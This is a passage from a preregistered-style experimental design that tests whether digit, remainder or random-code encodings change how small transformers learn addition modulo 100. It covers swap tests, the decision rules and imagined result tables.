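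Some computer chips avoid long chains of carries by adding each remainder independently, as *A Reconfigurable and Representation-Adaptive ISA-Based Architecture for Efficient DNN Acceleration* (2026) describes. Converting the result back into an ordinary number takes considerable extra work, according to *Applying the Residue Number System to Network Inference* (2017). A neural network with one token per answer can do this conversion with less work, because its output layer can give each answer one score for the remainder modulo 4 and another for the remainder modulo 25. Only the correct answer gets the highest score on both.

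The predictions should not include the order in which networks learn the columns. In *Shattered Compositionality*, networks adding four numbers improved at the higher digits first, even when the researchers reversed the digits of each input number. A digit network that gets the tens right before the units could still end up adding by columns.

### One primary metric

The primary metric is the share of runs in which the network adds in parts, holding one part of the answer separately from the rest. Both column addition and separate sums of remainders count. The metric does not distinguish between variants of the same overall strategy, such as the clock and pizza algorithms.

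A swap test determines whether the network trained in a run adds in parts. Suppose the original question is 37 + 85, with answer 22, and the donor question is 41 + 50, with answer 91.

| Part copied from the donor | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Units digit (1) | 21 |
| Remainder modulo 4 (3) | 47 |

Dividing 47 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, as with the donor's answer, and dividing it by 25 leaves 22, as with the original answer. Neither prediction equals the original answer or the donor's answer, so copying too much or too little would not produce either prediction.

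A script searches the activations at the equals sign, after each layer, for up to nine directions that make one of these swaps work. It uses half the questions for the search and the other half for the test. A run counts as adding in parts if either swap gives the predicted answer at least 80% of the time and swapping random directions does so less than 10% of the time. The script applies both tests in every arm, so the digit arm is judged the same way as the others.

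A secondary test swaps only the carry to check whether a digit network that adds in parts uses it as predicted. If the donor has no carry, the output should change from 22 to 12.

### Running the experiment

1. Split the pairs of numbers before encoding them. The questions 37 + 85 and 85 + 37 should be on the same side of the split, or a network could answer a test question by reversing one from training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by using only pairs with a > b. Keeping both orders together leaves 5,050 unordered pairs here. The experimenter assigns 30% to training, 10% to validation and 60% to testing.

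2. Give every arm the same tuning budget. Nanda and colleagues' settings are a reasonable centre for the search: a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and the whole training set at every step. Three learning rates, three weight decays and three seeds make 27 runs for each arm and depth, or 270 in total. The relabelled arm needs its own search, so that the noise estimate includes luck in tuning. These pilot runs also set one training length for all arms, for example twice what the slowest successful run needed.

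3. Fix the analysis, then train new networks. Five arms, two depths and 30 seeds make 300 runs. The 30 seeds consist of six initialisations on each of five new splits, which are the same in every arm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used one split of its 9,409 pairs for all experiments. This makes conditions comparable, but five shared splits do so too, without letting everything depend on one division of the data.

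4. Put reference networks through the same analysis. The experimenter writes three programs, which add by columns, by remainders and as whole numbers, and compiles each with Tracr for the single-token, digit and remainder encodings. The test should find addition in parts in the six networks that use columns or remainders, and not in the other three. If the labels follow the encoding instead of the program, the test is invalid. The script should also reject a set of untrained networks.

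5. Classify the networks blind. The script labels all 300 runs without knowing their arms. Two analysts then independently describe the strategy of six networks per arm and depth, 60 in all. Because every input has five positions and every network has 100 possible answers, the analysts can work from the activations at the equals sign, listed by the numbers being added. This hides the encoding from them.

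The models have either two or four layers. A single layer would put the split encodings at a disadvantage, because attention would bring all four symbols to the equals sign before an MLP could combine the two symbols of each number. With two layers, the first can combine 3 and 7 into 37, and the second can add 85.

### The decision rule

The experimenter writes down this rule before the 300 runs begin:

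1. The reference networks must get the right labels, and the single-token and relabelled arms must not differ with p < 0.01. If either check fails, the experimenter looks for a fault before comparing other arms.
2. At least 20 of the 30 runs in both arms of the main contrast must reach 99% test accuracy. Otherwise the experiment supports claims about how easily networks learn, but not about which strategy they learn.
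3. At a given depth, digits change the strategy if the digit and random-code arms differ by at least 30 percentage points, by more than the single-token and relabelled arms do, and with p < 0.025 on Fisher's exact test. This threshold is 0.05 divided by the two depths.
4. A claim that covers both depths requires the same direction of effect at both. If the results differ, the experimenter reports each depth separately and tests the interaction.
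5. A claim of no difference requires a 90% confidence interval between −20 and +20 points.

Each percentage is out of all 30 runs, including those that fail to generalise. If the true shares were 80% and 30%, the experiment would meet the conditions in item 3 about 95% of the time.

The rule requires a minimum difference as well as a low p-value because even a trivial difference can produce a low p-value in a large enough experiment. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared hundreds of networks with constant and ordinary attention, they found a p-value close to zero, but the distance between the two distributions was only 0.024. Both kinds were at least 0.097 from networks that simply add the embeddings.

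### Three imagined results

Each cell in the table below gives the number of runs out of 30 that add in parts, first with two layers and then with four. Suppose that at least 25 runs in every arm generalise and that the reference networks get the right labels.

| Arm | Clear effect | Reversal with depth | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | 3 / 2 | 4 / 5 | 9 / 10 |
| Relabelled | 5 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 15 / 11 |
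| Digits | 26 / 24 | 24 / 6 | 16 / 13 |
| Remainders | 28 / 29 | 27 / 22 | 20 / 18 |
| Random code | 4 / 2 | 6 / 17 | 11 / 12 |

In the clear-effect case, the digit arm is 73 points above the random-code arm at both depths, and both p-values are below 10⁻⁷. The experimenter can claim that the arithmetic structure of the digits makes these networks much more likely to add in parts. Splitting alone seems to matter little. At two layers, the random-code and single-token arms differ by 3 points, with a 90% interval from about −11 to +18, which meets the rule for no difference.

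These counts would not show that digit networks carry, since separate sums of remainders also satisfy the primary metric, so the carry swap has to establish that. The counts also wouldn't show that one structured encoding is cleaner than the other, because 26 and 28 runs out of 30 are nearly the same. The experimenter could compare the success rates of swaps in those runs, but a difference might come from the unequal symbol counts instead of the carry.

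In the reversal, digits raise the share by 60 points with two layers and lower it by 37 points with four. Both differences are significant (p = 0.000006 and p = 0.007). Averaging over depth would give an increase of 12 points, which describes neither the two-layer nor the four-layer networks. One possible explanation is that the deeper digit networks have enough layers to combine the digits into whole numbers and rotate them, while the deeper random-code networks convert each number into its remainders.

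This result supports the claim that arithmetic structure affects the strategy at both depths, but not the claim that digits generally favour addition in parts. It also doesn't prove that depth causes the reversal, because the four-layer networks have almost twice as many weights and tuning may have given them different learning rates. The experimenter could train narrower four-layer networks with as many weights as the shallower ones, and check whether the reversal also appears in tuning runs with equal settings.

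In the noise result, the digit arm is 17 points above the random-code arm at two layers (p = 0.30). The relabelled arm is 20 points above the single-token arm at the same depth (p = 0.19), even though the true difference between those two arms is zero. At four layers, both gaps are 3 points. The experimenter therefore has no evidence that digits change the strategy.

Digits could still have a substantial effect despite the noise result, because the 90% interval for the main contrast at two layers runs from about −4 to +38 points. With shares near 45%, showing that the two arms differ by less than 20 points would take about 106 runs per arm. The result is therefore inconclusive, and the experimenter should either report it that way or plan a larger experiment with new seeds.

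### Limits of the task

Even a clear effect would apply only to addition. Remainders can also be multiplied independently, but chip designers find division and comparison much harder with them. You can tell that 85 is larger than 37 from the first digits, but there is no simple way to tell from their remainder pairs, (1, 10) and (1, 12). An encoding that gives the simplest mechanism for addition might therefore give the most complicated one for comparing two numbers.

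The experiment also can't show the effect of changing the output encoding, because every answer is one token. Its results don't apply directly to pretrained language models, which have already learned a great deal about digits from text.

Two-digit numbers also leave out the hardest part of column addition, which is passing a carry through several columns. Only one carry affects the answer, so the experiment can't show whether a network would do this correctly in longer numbers. Addition modulo 1000 would be a natural next task. A carry can then pass through the tens column, as in 347 + 258, and the remainders modulo 8 and 125 still identify every number. However, there are a million questions instead of 10,000, and the remainder arm becomes even more lopsided, with 8 symbols in one place and 125 in the other.
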